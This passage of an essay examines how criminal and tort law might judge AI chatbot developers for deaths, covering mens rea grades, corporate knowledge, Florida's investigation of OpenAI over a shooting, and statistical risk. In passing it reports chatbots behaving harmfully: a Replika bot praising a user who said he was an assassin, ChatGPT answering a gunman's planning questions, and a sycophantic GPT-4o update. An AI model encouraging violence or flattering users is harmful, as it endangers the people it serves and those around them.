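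Lin's worry about targeting also applies, in a changed form, to trained AI systems. The hypothetical tutoring chatbot had no rule singling out pupils who wrote in dialect, but it still burdened them more than other pupils.

The lesson from Basl and Behrends matters most for a learned system. Suppose the crisis chatbot company could halve the chatbot's bad replies with extra training, preventing one expected death a year, but the training would also make the chatbot worse at answering questions about medicines, causing three expected deaths among other users. If the company decides against the training, it lets one more person in crisis die than it had to, but it does not aim at that death and has a good reason for its choice. It should still look for another remedy, such as a separate safeguard that operates only in crisis conversations.

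It is hard to say which of these deaths the company would cause and which it would merely allow. A car has a path it will follow unless it swerves, but a chatbot has no such default before its first release, because each possible mix of training creates different risks for different people. A rule that protects whoever would be safe if the developer did nothing therefore gives no guidance at that stage, unless doing nothing means not releasing the chatbot.

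## What state of mind does criminal law look for in a developer?

US regulators could object to Tesla's rolling stops without showing that anyone at the company wanted people to get hurt. But to convict someone of a serious crime, prosecutors must usually prove mens rea, the state of mind that the crime requires, as well as the harmful act.

Many American states have borrowed definitions from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 1962. It has four grades of fault. For someone who causes a death, they work like this:

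| Grade | What the person thought | Nearest term elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Causing the death was their conscious aim | Direct intent |
| Knowledge | They were aware that the death was practically certain | Oblique or indirect intent |
| Recklessness | They consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death | Dolus eventualis or conscious negligence |
| Negligence | They were unaware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death, but should have been aware of it | Unconscious negligence |

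For recklessness and negligence, ignoring or missing the risk must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

Purpose corresponds closely to intended harm. Foreseen harm can fall under knowledge or recklessness, depending on how likely the person thought it was. The word "unjustifiable" has much the same role as the fourth condition of double effect, which requires a serious enough reason for allowing the harm. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation knows the patient may die, but she is not reckless if the operation is the patient's best chance.

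English lawyers speak of oblique intent when a person does not aim at a result but realises that their act is virtually certain to cause it. In R v Woollin (1998), a man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The House of Lords held that a jury may find intent if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised this. The trial judge had referred only to a substantial risk, so the Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

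In Germany, the Netherlands and some other civil-law countries, courts can treat a killing as intentional even if the killer only foresaw that someone might die and accepted it. Lawyers call this dolus eventualis. A killer who saw the danger but trusted that nothing would happen was only consciously negligent. If two drivers each kill someone by overtaking on the same blind bend, whether each killing counts as intentional may therefore depend only on what the driver told himself about the risk. Simons (2014), in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, calls acceptance a "notoriously vague and controversial" criterion.

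The managers of the crisis chatbot company could hardly say they trusted that nothing would happen, because their own forecast is two deaths a year. A German prosecutor might argue that they accepted those deaths. But German lawyers generally attribute a death to someone only if that person's act unjustifiably increased the risk of it, so the managers could reply that the chatbot does far more good than harm.

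### Crimes that require purpose, and murder

For some crimes, the law follows double effect in distinguishing what a person aims at from what they only foresee. Simons mentions attempts, treason and helping another person commit a crime, where foresight is often not enough to convict. In Haupt v United States (1947), a father had sheltered his son, who had come from Germany as a saboteur, and helped him get a car and a job. The trial judge told the jury to acquit the father of treason if he meant only to help his son as an individual, and not to help Germany or injure the United States. The jury convicted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

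Murder is different because, under the Model Penal Code, killing someone knowingly is murder, just as killing them on purpose is. A man who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on a parcel in its hold is a murderer, even though he does not need the passengers to die and might be delighted if they all survived.

This is consistent with double effect, because an insurance payment is far too trivial a reason to let the passengers die. When a killing has no justification, lawmakers have often decided that the difference between killing on purpose and killing knowingly is too small to affect the charge.

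The Code also counts a reckless killing as murder if it shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Typical examples are firing into an occupied house and playing Russian roulette with another person.

### Belief and indifference

Of the four grades, all but purpose depend on what a person believed or should have believed. Simons objects that they take too little account of how much the person cared. He compares two manufacturers. One carefully studies the risks of a design and wrongly concludes that the benefits slightly outweigh them. The other does no research because it wants to rush its product to market. The second is more to blame, even though the first knows more about the danger.

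Ordinary people may not give much weight to small differences in belief either. Simons cites an experiment in which Francis Shen and colleagues asked people to sort descriptions of harmful acts into the four grades and to choose punishments. The participants could reliably tell purpose from knowledge, and recklessness from negligence, but not knowledge from recklessness.

Claire Finkelstein devised a case that seems to contradict criminal law's ranking of purpose as worse than knowledge. One arsonist burns down her house to kill the man asleep inside, because she is the beneficiary of his life insurance. Another burns down her house to collect the insurance on the building. She knows that the fire will kher sleeping guest and that he would leave in an hour, but she doesn't want to wait. The second arsonist seems worse, even though she only foresees the death.

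Simons agrees with this verdict but still thinks that purpose is worse than knowledge, all else being equal. The second arsonist is so bad because she could have got the money without killing anyone by spending an extra hour. He imagines a bomber pilot with the same fault. The pilot could destroy an enemy camp just as effectively after the children in the school next door had gone home, but he attacks now so that he can see more of the World Cup final.

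Simons calls this fault culpable indifference, meaning a lack of proper concern for other people's rights and interests. He doesn't think we can measure it simply by the value someone places on the victim's life. A torturer who takes care to keep his victim alive so that he can prolong the pain is no better than one who doesn't. Simons would also consider the person's motives, the alternatives available, and any attempt to reduce the risk.

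But he thinks an attitude should affect punishment only if it influenced what the person did. A reckless driver who hopes a pedestrian will die deserves no extra punishment if the hope made no difference to his driving. Similarly, an engineer's callous joke about users would matter only if it helped explain a decision about the product.

This account applies well to developers. If a safety fix would have taken an afternoon, and the crisis chatbot company skipped it to release its product a day before a competitor, the company would resemble the arsonist who wouldn't wait an hour. The comparison would be unfair if the fix would have made the chatbot useless to most people in crisis. The account's drawback, as Simons admits, is that it is vague. A finding of extreme indifference can turn manslaughter into murder, and people need to know in advance what will expose them to a much longer sentence.

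### Programmers of cars and weapons

Bo (2024), in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, considers whether programmers could be guilty of a crime when a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon kills someone. She begins with the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was allegedly streaming television on her phone. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of Uber a year later, but in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

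In November 2019, eight months after the investigation of Uber ended, the National Transportation Safety Board found failings by the company as well as by Vasquez. Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, as Herzberg did. Bo regards the case as typical of a tendency to blame the users of such systems instead of their programmers.

Bo's own analysis starts with what programmers control. They design the algorithm, so they could be responsible if a poor design makes a car misjudge what is in front of it. They do not control faulty data from another car, or a pedestrian who unexpectedly slips into the road. They are responsible for a hacker's attack only if they should have foreseen it and protected the car. She also tends to excuse programmers when the error comes from mislabelled training data. If a car learned its behaviour from raw data, she would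 ask whether the programmer could have foreseen the particular risk.

Programming an autonomous drone to decide when to fire is harder than programming it to fly, because the laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and this depends heavily on context. Enemies will also jam signals, disguise targets and change tactics, so a weapon may fail in ways its programmers could not have predicted. But programmers may adjust a weapon shortly before or even during an operation, when they may know a good deal about the particular attack.

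Bo then turns to causation. The victim would usually have lived if any one of many people had chosen differently, so showing this about the programmer is not enough. She favours theories on which the death must also result from a risk that the programmer could foresee and had a duty to prevent as part of the job. A programmer who works on recognising pedestrians might be responsible for a failure to recognise one, but not for a confusing dashboard that somebody else designed.

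The required state of mind depends on the crime. Someone who deliberately programs a car to kill is plainly guilty, so Bo concentrates on harm nobody intended. Recklessness or negligence can be enough for a conviction over a death on the road, and in Germany dolus eventualis is enough for intentional manslaughter. Negligence is not enough for a war crime. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for indiscriminate attacks, but lawyers disagree about whether it is enough under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. Bo warns that if recklessness is not enough, programmers will escape responsibility for most of the war crimes likely to involve autonomous weapons.

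She argues that programmers' guilt depends largely on which risks they could foresee when they made their decisions. But she thinks their control lasts from the first design work through the system's use, so what they know at each update matters too.

Some of Bo's assumptions fit chatbot companies badly. She treats labelling data as somebody else's job, but a chatbot's developer instructs the people who do it. She also assumes that programmers do not yet have a duty to guard against failures in learned systems, because they do not know enough about how such systems fail, although she expects that they may learn. The failure rates that OpenAI and Anthropic now publish suggest that developers know much more about at least some failures. A developer might test less in order to foresee less, but this would give it only limited protection under Bo's approach, which covers risks that a programmer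 should have foreseen.

### How a company can have a guilty mind

Hundreds of people may help build a chatbot, and perhaps none of them knows enough to be guilty of a crime. Prosecutors can charge the company instead. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a Pinto, a car whose fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions. In 2020 the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire started by one of its ageing power lines.

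A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute a person's state of mind to it. Under US federal law, a company is generally guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Model Penal Code sets a higher bar for convicting a company of most serious crimes, requiring that the board or a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated the crime.

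English courts traditionally looked for the company's "directing mind". In Tesco v Nattrass (1971), a supermarket advertised cut-price washing powder but charged a customer the full price, because the shop's manager had not checked the shelves properly. The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds was not Tesco's directing mind, so his fault was not the company's. This approach favours large companies, whose directors are furthest from daily operations.

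Some American courts have tried to solve this problem with collective knowledge. In United States v Bank of New England (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury to add together what all the employees knew, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and a colleague knew another, the bank counted as knowing both. The appeals court approved this instruction because otherwise a company could avoid guilt by dividing up its knowledge.

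Critics reply that combining what individual employees innocently know does not create a guilty mind. In United States v Science Applications International Corporation, a 2010 civil fraud case, a different appeals court rejected the approach for a similar reason. Even in the Bank of New England case, the judges relied partly on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

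Employees' collective knowledge is better evidence that a company should have known about a danger than that it did know. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, testers had felt a vague unease and staff had discussed sycophancy, but apparently nobody had concluded that the update would hurt people. Combining what they knew does not show that the company believed it would, but does suggest that the company had enough information to investigate further.

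### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded at least five others at Florida State University. A year later the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports Uthmeier's claim that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT what type of gun and ammunition to use and when he would find more people on campus. Perry's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that Ikner also asked how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention.

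Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is a principal and is as guilty as the person who carries it out. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that his office would charge ChatGPT with murder if it were a person.

This comparison leaves out the state of mind that such a person would need to be an accomplice. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, an accomplice must have consciously intended the crime to take place. A librarian who answered the same questions without suspecting anything would not be an accomplice. Since ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors would have to find that intention in somebody at OpenAI.

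English law similarly requires an accessory to intend to assist or encourage the crime, though a few words of encouragement can be enough (Krook 2026, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*). Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who climbed into the grounds of a royal residence in 2021 with a crossbow, planning to kill the queen. Chail had told a chatbot on the companion app Replika that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. Krook thinks a human who encouraged Chail in this way would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The judge did not focus on the liability of Replika's maker. To deal with such gaps, Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers, which would not require a guilty mind.

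The US Supreme Court has also been reluctant to treat the provider of a general service as an accomplice. In a civil case, Twitter v Taamneh (2023), it held that social media companies had not aided and abetted a terrorist attack merely by knowingly letting Islamic State use their platforms as other people did.

Uthmeier's subpoenas could reveal what people at OpenAI knew. The demands listed in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) include policies and "internal training materials" from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also include organisation charts and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT.

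The phrase "training materials" probably refers to training for staff. The published list does not include the data and rewards that shaped the model, or its pre-release test results. Those would be better evidence of what OpenAI decided, or failed to notice, about the chatbot's replies.

OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT did not encourage violence and gave factual answers that were widely available online. In May 2026 the widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the men who died, sued the company. According to CyberScoop, she argues in her complaint that Ikner's questions, taken together, made it clear that he might be planning to hurt people. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) counters that ChatGPT gave neutral information in response to questions that were not obviously murderous.

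A woman wounded in the shooting filed another suit in July. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss one of the suits over the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

Uthmeier's office also expanded its investigation to cover the murders of two University of South Florida doctoral students, because the main suspect had used ChatGPT. In September Uthmeier was still asking how much executives had known and intended, and he called for new criminal penalties, including heavy fines and court-ordered monitoring, for companies whose chatbots contribute to crimes. Later that month he tried to stop OpenAI's development work through a separate civil case, as WFSU News' *Florida's Attorney General wants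 to stop OpenAI development* (2026) reported. As of early December, there appear to be no reports that Florida has charged OpenAI or closed the criminal investigation.

### What prosecutors could prove

Uthmeier has said he will examine "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". Knowing about a danger and failing to notice it are different grades of fault, and neither is purpose. Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting or that any company plan depended on one. The lack of public evidence of purpose is a serious problem for the aiding and abetting theory.

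To prove knowledge, prosecutors would have to show that somebody at OpenAI was practically certain that ChatGPT was helping to plan a killing. Ikner's messages were on the company's computers, but there is no public evidence that any employee read them before the shooting. Collective knowledge would not help prosecutors here, because it combines what employees know, and counting everything a chatbot has processed as the company's knowledge would go much further than that.

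Prosecutors might argue that OpenAI was wilfully blind, meaning that it suspected the truth and deliberately avoided checking. Simons gives the example of a man who carries a locked box for a known marijuana dealer and has the key, but never looks inside. The man has reason to suspect that particular box, whereas a company that knows some of its hundreds of millions of users must be dangerous has only statistical knowledge, unless it also ignores warnings about a particular account.

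OpenAI did have such a warning before an attack in British Columbia in February 2026 that killed eight people. According to NPR, the company's systems had flagged the alleged attacker's messages, and some staff were alarmed enough to consider telling the police. OpenAI banned the account but decided not to report it, and the user opened another. The warning makes it easier to argue that someone at the company knowingly took a risk. But failing to report a danger is an omission, which is usually a crime only if there was a duty to act.

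For the Florida shooting, recklessness is probably the most serious state of mind that new evidence could support. Prosecutors would need to show that managers knew before April 2025 of a substantial risk that ChatGPT would help people plan violence, and that they disregarded it without a good reason. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, draw a comparison with the evidence in a New Mexico case in which a jury found Meta civilly liable for harm to children. Meta had received repeated warnings about specific failures but kept the designs that contributed to them. Florida's civil suit alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings, but no comparable record about violent users appears to be public.

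Negligence fits the known facts best, since it requires only that OpenAI should have recognised the danger. A system that judges each message separately can easily miss a pattern that would worry a human reader. In 2026 OpenAI described notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones, but this does not prove that a reasonable company would have had such a safeguard a year earlier. Ordinary carelessness is also not enough for manslaughter in Florida, which requires "culpable negligence", meaning gross carelessness close to recklessness.

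A manslaughter charge would also require proof that ChatGPT's answers helped to cause the deaths. If Ikner could have found the same information with a search engine, he might have killed the same people without the chatbot. Causation is less of an obstacle to an aiding and abetting charge, because an accomplice's help need not be essential to the crime. But that charge requires an intention to help the crime happen, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have had.

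## Is knowing that someone will be harmed the same as knowing who?

Prosecutors in the Florida case would have to prove that someone at OpenAI knew about one gunman's plans. The crisis chatbot company, by contrast, can predict from its own figures that people will die, but not who they will be.

Two expected deaths in a million conversations come to a risk of 1 in 500,000 for each person in crisis. That is roughly the chance that 160 miles of driving in the United States will end in a death. But if each conversation is with a different person and the deaths are independent of one another, the chance of at least one death in a year is

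1 − (1 − 1/500,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻² ≈ 0.86

That leaves a 14% chance of no deaths. Over three years the company should expect six, and the chance of at least one rises above 99%.

The Model Penal Code counts practical certainty of a death as knowledge. It defines homicide as causing the death of "another human being", and it doesn't require the killer to know which one. On a literal reading, a company that plans to run this chatbot for three years kills knowingly and so commits murder. A company that plans only one year ahead might not be guilty, since an 86% chance of a death falls short of practical certainty. Hardly anyone would accept either result, and the same reading would also make people who build motorways murderers.

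Lawyers distinguish two kinds of knowledge. Individualised knowledge is awareness that an act will probably harm a particular person. Statistical knowledge is awareness that an activity will almost certainly harm someone, without knowing whom. The distinction can't simply depend on knowing the victims' names. A man who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on a parcel has individualised knowledge even if he has never seen the passenger list, because he knows that whoever is on board will die.

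### Why digging a tunnel is not murder

The criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish used tunnelling to illustrate the problem. A contractor who digs a long tunnel may know from experience that a few workers will die in accidents, however careful everybody is, and the law still lets him dig. But if one worker is trapped in the path of the digging machine, and the contractor orders it forward because a rescue would take a week, he has plainly committed murder, even though only one person dies.

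Simons defends this pattern of judgement in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He thinks that acting with statistical knowledge is ordinarily much less culpable than acting with individualised knowledge, and proposes principles to explain why.

Two of them say that scale alone does not make an agent more culpable. If a small risk is justified, taking it very often or exposing a great many people to it does not make it a more serious kind of wrong, even though someone will almost certainly be harmed eventually.

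A delivery business shows the appeal of this idea. A careful van driver may work for forty years without hurting anyone, but a firm with 10,000 equally careful drivers can be fairly sure that one of its vans will be in a fatal crash this year. If that knowledge made the firm a killer, it could become innocent by splitting into a thousand small firms, even though the streets would be no safer. Merging companies raises the same problem in reverse. Suppose three companies each run a crisis chatbot like the one in the example, and each has an 86% chance of causing a death this year. If they merge, the new company is practically certain to cause one, but the chatbots' users are in no more danger than before.

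Another of Simons's principles, on highly concentrated risk, is that knowingly exposing one person or a small group to a high risk of serious harm is usually far more culpable than spreading low risks over many people. This explains the difference between the ordinary tunnel case and the trapped worker case without relying on whether anyone knows who the victim is.

It also suggests that the crisis chatbot company should check how the risk is spread across users, as well as the average. Suppose its tests show that almost all the danger comes from one flaw. When someone mentions a certain rare medicine, the chatbot misstates the lethal dose, and each such reply has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a death. About 20 people a year mention the medicine. The company should still expect two deaths, and the chance of at least one is 88%, almost the same as before. But each of those 20 people faces 50,000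 times the risk that each person faced in the original case. The company still doesn't know who they will be, yet releasing the chatbot with that flaw seems much worse, and is closer to sending the machine towards the trapped worker.

A low risk to each person does not always make a killing less serious. In 1982, somebody put cyanide into capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and seven people in the Chicago area died. The manufacturer withdrew about 31 million bottles. Suppose instead that a manufacturer learns that three of the three million capsules in a batch contain cyanide, and ships the batch anyway to protect its quarterly results. Most people would still call shipping the batch murder, even though each capsule carries a risk of one in a million, which is lower than the risk from a conversation with the crisis chatbot.

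Simons makes an exception for such cases: when conduct is extremely unjustified, statistical knowledge can be as culpable as individualised knowledge. The exception is needed, but much of the dispute then becomes how bad the reason for acting has to be for the exception to apply. Nobody could defend shipping the capsules. It is far easier to defend a company that releases a chatbot which comforts hundreds of thousands of people and which it has tried hard to improve. A company that skips an afternoon's work on a known flaw is much closer to the capsule case.

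### Predictable injuries in tort law

American courts have met the same difficulty in claims for compensation, because tort law uses "intent" more broadly than philosophers do. Under tort law, a person can intend a harm without aiming at it, if they are substantially certain that it will follow. If statistical knowledge that someone will be harmed were enough, any large business would be committing intentional wrongs all the time.

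A comment in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law on injuries, addresses this question. A landowner who commissions a high-rise can predict that some builders will be badly hurt, a railway company can predict serious accidents over the years, and a knife maker can predict that customers will cut themselves. The comment says that none of them causes these injuries intentionally. It would limit the test of substantial certainty to cases where the defendant knows the conduct will harm a particular victim, or someone in a small class of people within a localised area.

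In Shaw v Brown and Williamson (1997), a lorry driver who did not smoke had developed lung cancer after years of sharing a cab with a colleague who smoked Brown and Williamson's cigarettes. He sued the company for battery, which requires an intentional contact. A federal court in Maryland rejected the claim. The company may have known that smoke from its cigarettes would reach some non-smokers, but the court held that this general knowledge was not intent towards any of them.

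Under these rules the crisis chatbot's victims could not show intent either, though they could still try to show negligence. The rare-medicine version is harder because 20 people a year is a small class, but they might live anywhere. Requiring victims to be in a localised area makes sense for explosions or factory dust, but it suits a product that people use at home rather badly. Simons's principle about concentrated risk seems to identify more accurately what matters, since the danger to those 20 people would be the same if they all lived in one street.

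### Heinzerling's objection

This may seem to make it too easy to justify killing people by exposing many of them to a one-in-a-million risk of death. Heinzerling (2000), in *The Rights of Statistical People*, objects to treating deaths differently because they appear in a forecast. She mainly criticises regulators' use of cost-benefit analysis. When a factory's pollution will kill people, analysts ask whether preventing the deaths would cost more than the lives are worth. Yet nobody thinks a man may shoot his neighbour because the death is worth $10 million to him and economists value a life at less. At the time, the US Environmental Protection Agency valued a life at $5.8 million and the Department of Transportation at $2.5 million. The analysts who helped develop such figures insisted that the figures applied only to "statistical" lives.

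Heinzerling considers whether the difference could be justified because we care more about victims we can identify, such as a girl stuck in a well. She doubts that we do. When the poisoned Tylenol was on sale, nobody knew who would swallow it, yet the response was enormous. People in big cities can identify the homeless people they walk past every day, but give them little or nothing. After the 1999 earthquake in Turkey, rescuers flew halfway around the world to dig out people they knew only by their cries. She suspects that we respond more to victims we can identify *with*, which would be an indefensible basis for anyone's rights.

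She adds that almost anyone in danger can be described either way. A homeless man can be described as an identified person who needs a meal tonight or as an instance of poverty, which has many causes and no quick remedy. The crisis chatbot company can likewise describe the same forecast as "a risk of 1 in 500,000 per conversation" or "two of the people who will ask us for help this year", and a manager who hears only the first may find it easier to approve the release.

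The other suggestion is that statistical deaths are uncertain. Risk assessments rest on assumptions, such as that people respond to a chemical as rats do, and critics have mocked assessments that assume children eat contaminated soil all day. Heinzerling replies that uncertainty is a reason to adjust the probabilities, not to value the lives less. The assumptions can also understate the risk, since many studies of workplace hazards covered only white male workers, who may be hardier than other people exposed to the same substances.

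Her reply matters for the chatbot, because uncertainty affects what a company knows without necessarily affecting how much it should do. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that bad replies are harmless, and a 50% chance that each one adds 1 in 2,500 to the person's risk of death. It should still expect two deaths a year, half of the four it would expect if it were sure the replies were harmful. But the chance of at least one death in the first year is only 49%, and it can never exceed 50%, however long the chatbot runs. The company no longer knows that anybody will die, so a rule that applies only to knowing killing will not cover this case, even though the company's reason to prevent the expected deaths is as strong as before.

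Heinzerling disputes some analysts' claim that a statistical life is only a sum of small risks and not a life. Those analysts count a death for less if it will happen later or cost the victim fewer years. She thinks these adjustments make sense only if the analysts have in mind a person who dies.

In a later essay, *Knowing Killing and Environmental Law* (2006), she argues that the moral commitment against knowing killing should play a role in environmental decisions. Other lawyers have applied the idea to criminal law. In *Environmens Rea*, Moffa considers whether officials could be criminally culpable for environmental policies, and argues that it does not matter if the identities of the dead are unknown. Arkush and Braman (2024) argue that American prosecutors could charge fossil fuel companies with every type of homicide except first-degree murder, which they do not assess.

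Heinzerling is right that the victims are real, and Simons's view is consistent with that. A worker who dies in an ordinary tunnelling accident loses as much as the one in front of the machine, but the contractor did something different to each of them. Her argument therefore bears mostly on how heavily a company must count the deaths when it asks whether a release is justified. It does not show that everyone who goes ahead with statistical knowledge is as culpable as someone who kills a person in front of him. Arkush and Braman's conclusion also covers several kinds of homicide, some of which require only recklessness or negligence. A prosecutor can pursue those without proving that statistical knowledge is equivalent to individualised knowledge.

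### One release or a million replies

Simons's principles about scale seem most convincing when the agent performs many small acts. The delivery firm's drivers make separate trips, each with its own purpose and a slight risk. If every trip is justified, it is hard to see how the whole year's driving could be murder. A chatbot company might make the same argument about its chatbot's replies.

But the company approves a single policy, which then governs a million conversations, most of them with no further human choice. Someone could argue that the release is one act that is practically certain to kill someone within three years. On this view the company is more like the manufacturer who ships the batch of capsules than the firm with 10,000 careful drivers.

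Counting acts is a poor way to settle this. The owner of the tunnel also signs one contract, but the accidents are still not murders. The manufacturer could post each of its three million capsules in a separate envelope, and the killing would be no less serious. The chatbot company could have released its system to one city at a time, with a meeting for each city, and exposed the same people to the same risk.

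The important question is whether the justification for a single reply still holds for all of them together. The part that rests on benefits mostly does, because a second person in crisis who gets a good reply benefits as much as the first. Doubling the number of conversations therefore doubles the good along with the harm. The work of taking precautions need not double, because a developer can often correct a policy once and improve every later reply.

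Suppose a safety filter would cost $1 million a year to run and would halve the bad replies. For the company in the example, that is $1 per crisis conversation, and the filter would prevent one expected death a year. A small competitor with 1,000 crisis conversations a year would pay $1,000 for each and could expect to prevent one death in a thousand years, so it might reasonably spend its money on something else. The large company does not have that excuse, since the filter would be worth buying even at the Department of Transportation's old figure of $2.5 million per life, which Heinzerling thought it wrong to use at all.

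So a person using the large company's chatbot can face the same risk as a person using the small one's, while the large company is more to blame for leaving the risk in place. This doesn't contradict Simons, who says only that scale alone makes no difference, but the biggest developers can take only limited comfort from his principles. A tunnel contractor has to deal with falling rocks, bad air and faulty machinery separately, at a cost that grows with the length of the tunnel. A developer who can fix a known fault for everybody with a single correction has far less reason to let it continue.

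A single policy also makes mistakes less independent. If one of the firm's drivers is worse than his record suggests, the other 9,999 are unaffected. But if the company estimates from its tests that 1% of replies are bad when the true rate is 5%, the error applies to every conversation, and the company should have expected ten deaths a year. The company therefore has reason to begin with a limited release and check the rate before expanding.

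### Whether measuring harm adds to guilt

Suppose two developers have identical chatbots. One spends months testing and finds that 1% of replies to people in crisis are bad, while the other does no testing. If guilt depended only on knowledge, the careful developer would be guiltier, and its lawyers might advise it to stop testing.

Ford's experience with the Pinto gave companies some reason to fear this. Besides the Indiana prosecution, Ford faced a civil case over a 1972 crash in California. A Pinto stalled on a freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver died and her passenger, a thirteen-year-old boy, was severely burned. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. The judge cut this to $3.5 million.

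The best-remembered document from the affair is a 1973 Ford memo on fires caused by leaking fuel. It estimated that a change costing $11 per vehicle would prevent 180 deaths from burns, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. It valued each death at $200,000, each injury at $67,000 and each vehicle at $700, for a total benefit of $49.5 million. Making the change to 12.5 million cars and light trucks would have cost $137 million.

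The memo became a symbol of a company that let customers die in fires because paying for their deaths was cheaper than preventing them. The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that this was largely a misunderstanding. Ford had written the memo for the federal safety regulator and had taken the $200,000 figure from that regulator. The memo concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, for vehicles sold by all American manufacturers, so it was not a decision about the Pinto's vulnerability to being hit from behind.

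The evidence about the Pinto itself was damaging in a different way, because Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel system could fail in rear-end collisions at quite low speeds. Improvements would have cost between a few dollars and about $15 a car. The tests made it possible to prove what Ford knew, but the complaint was that Ford had learned of a serious danger and put off a cheap remedy. Ford would hardly have deserved praise for not testing the car at all.

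In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi tested how jurors respond when a company weighs the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. He gave nearly 500 adults who were eligible for jury service different accounts of a car company that could have paid to correct a dangerous fault in its vehicles. In some versions the company had done this analysis, and the value it placed on a life varied. The mock jurors tended to punish the company more severely when it had done the analysis. They also tended to set larger awards when the company had placed a higher value on life, probably because they took the bigger number as a starting point for their own.

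That second finding makes it hard to argue that the jurors judged indifference carefully, since a company that values its customers' lives more highly is, by any ordinary standard, less indifferent to them. The participants read written summaries and decided alone. A real jury would hear from both sides and argue about the evidence, so it might do better. Still, the findings are a warning to any developer that keeps good records, and they fit the earlier evidence that people's moral disapproval affects what they think a company intended or knew.

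The law encourages ignorance less than jurors may. Johnson (2011), in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing*, points to a neglected phrase in the Model Penal Code. Under the Code, a court should judge how serious a risk was from "the circumstances known to" the defendant, for both recklessness and negligence. Johnson hopes to use this phrase to solve a puzzle about probability. Courts often ask how likely a death was, as a California court did when deciding whether a woman could be guilty of murder after her two large dogs killed a neighbour. But for an observer who knew every fact, the probability would be 1, since the death happened. Critics say that courts would have to invent a reasonable person who knows only some of the facts, and that nobody can say which ones.

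Johnson calculates the probability from what the defendant knew. He holds that a belief has to be at least true and justified to count as knowledge, so the calculation excludes the defendant's mistaken beliefs. It also excludes facts the defendant was unaware of.

On this account, the developer that tests nothing does not reduce the risk by being confident that its chatbot is safe, because that belief is false. It does know that people in crisis use chatbots, that other developers' models sometimes fail them, and that it has not checked its own. The probability of harm given those facts could easily be higher than the one its careful competitor has measured. But the calculation leaves out the particular flaw that a test would have revealed. If the chatbot misstates the lethal dose of that rare medicine and the developer has no idea of this, the developer has not taken a 1 in 10 risk with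 anyone's life in Johnson's sense. Johnson presents his method as a fair way to decide whether conduct was justified and lawful, and leaves open that culpability may require something more.

The doctrine of wilful blindness fills part of this gap. Under the Model Penal Code, a person counts as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe it doesn't. In Global-Tech v SEB (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court also required deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth. It held that a manufacturer met this standard when it copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him it was a copy.

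A developer that cancels a suicide test because early results look bad could be in the same position, but not one that never thought of running the test, although it may have been negligent. The Code's rule covers only existing facts, such as a chatbot's present rate of bad replies. Whether those replies will kill anyone is a prediction, and the Code still requires practical certainty for predictions. So wilful blindness might establish that a developer knew about its chatbot's bad replies, but prosecutors would have to prove separately what the developer thought would follow from them.

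In a sensible legal system, then, whether measuring a harm counts against a developer should depend on what the developer does next. If the careful developer in the pair finds the 1% failure rate, works to reduce it and releases a chatbot that does far more good than harm, its test results are evidence that it cared about the harm. If it finds a cheap remedy and doesn't use it, the same results show that it has no excuse. The developer that tests nothing exposes the same people to the same danger and gives up the chance to reduce it.

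### What OpenAI knows from its own figures

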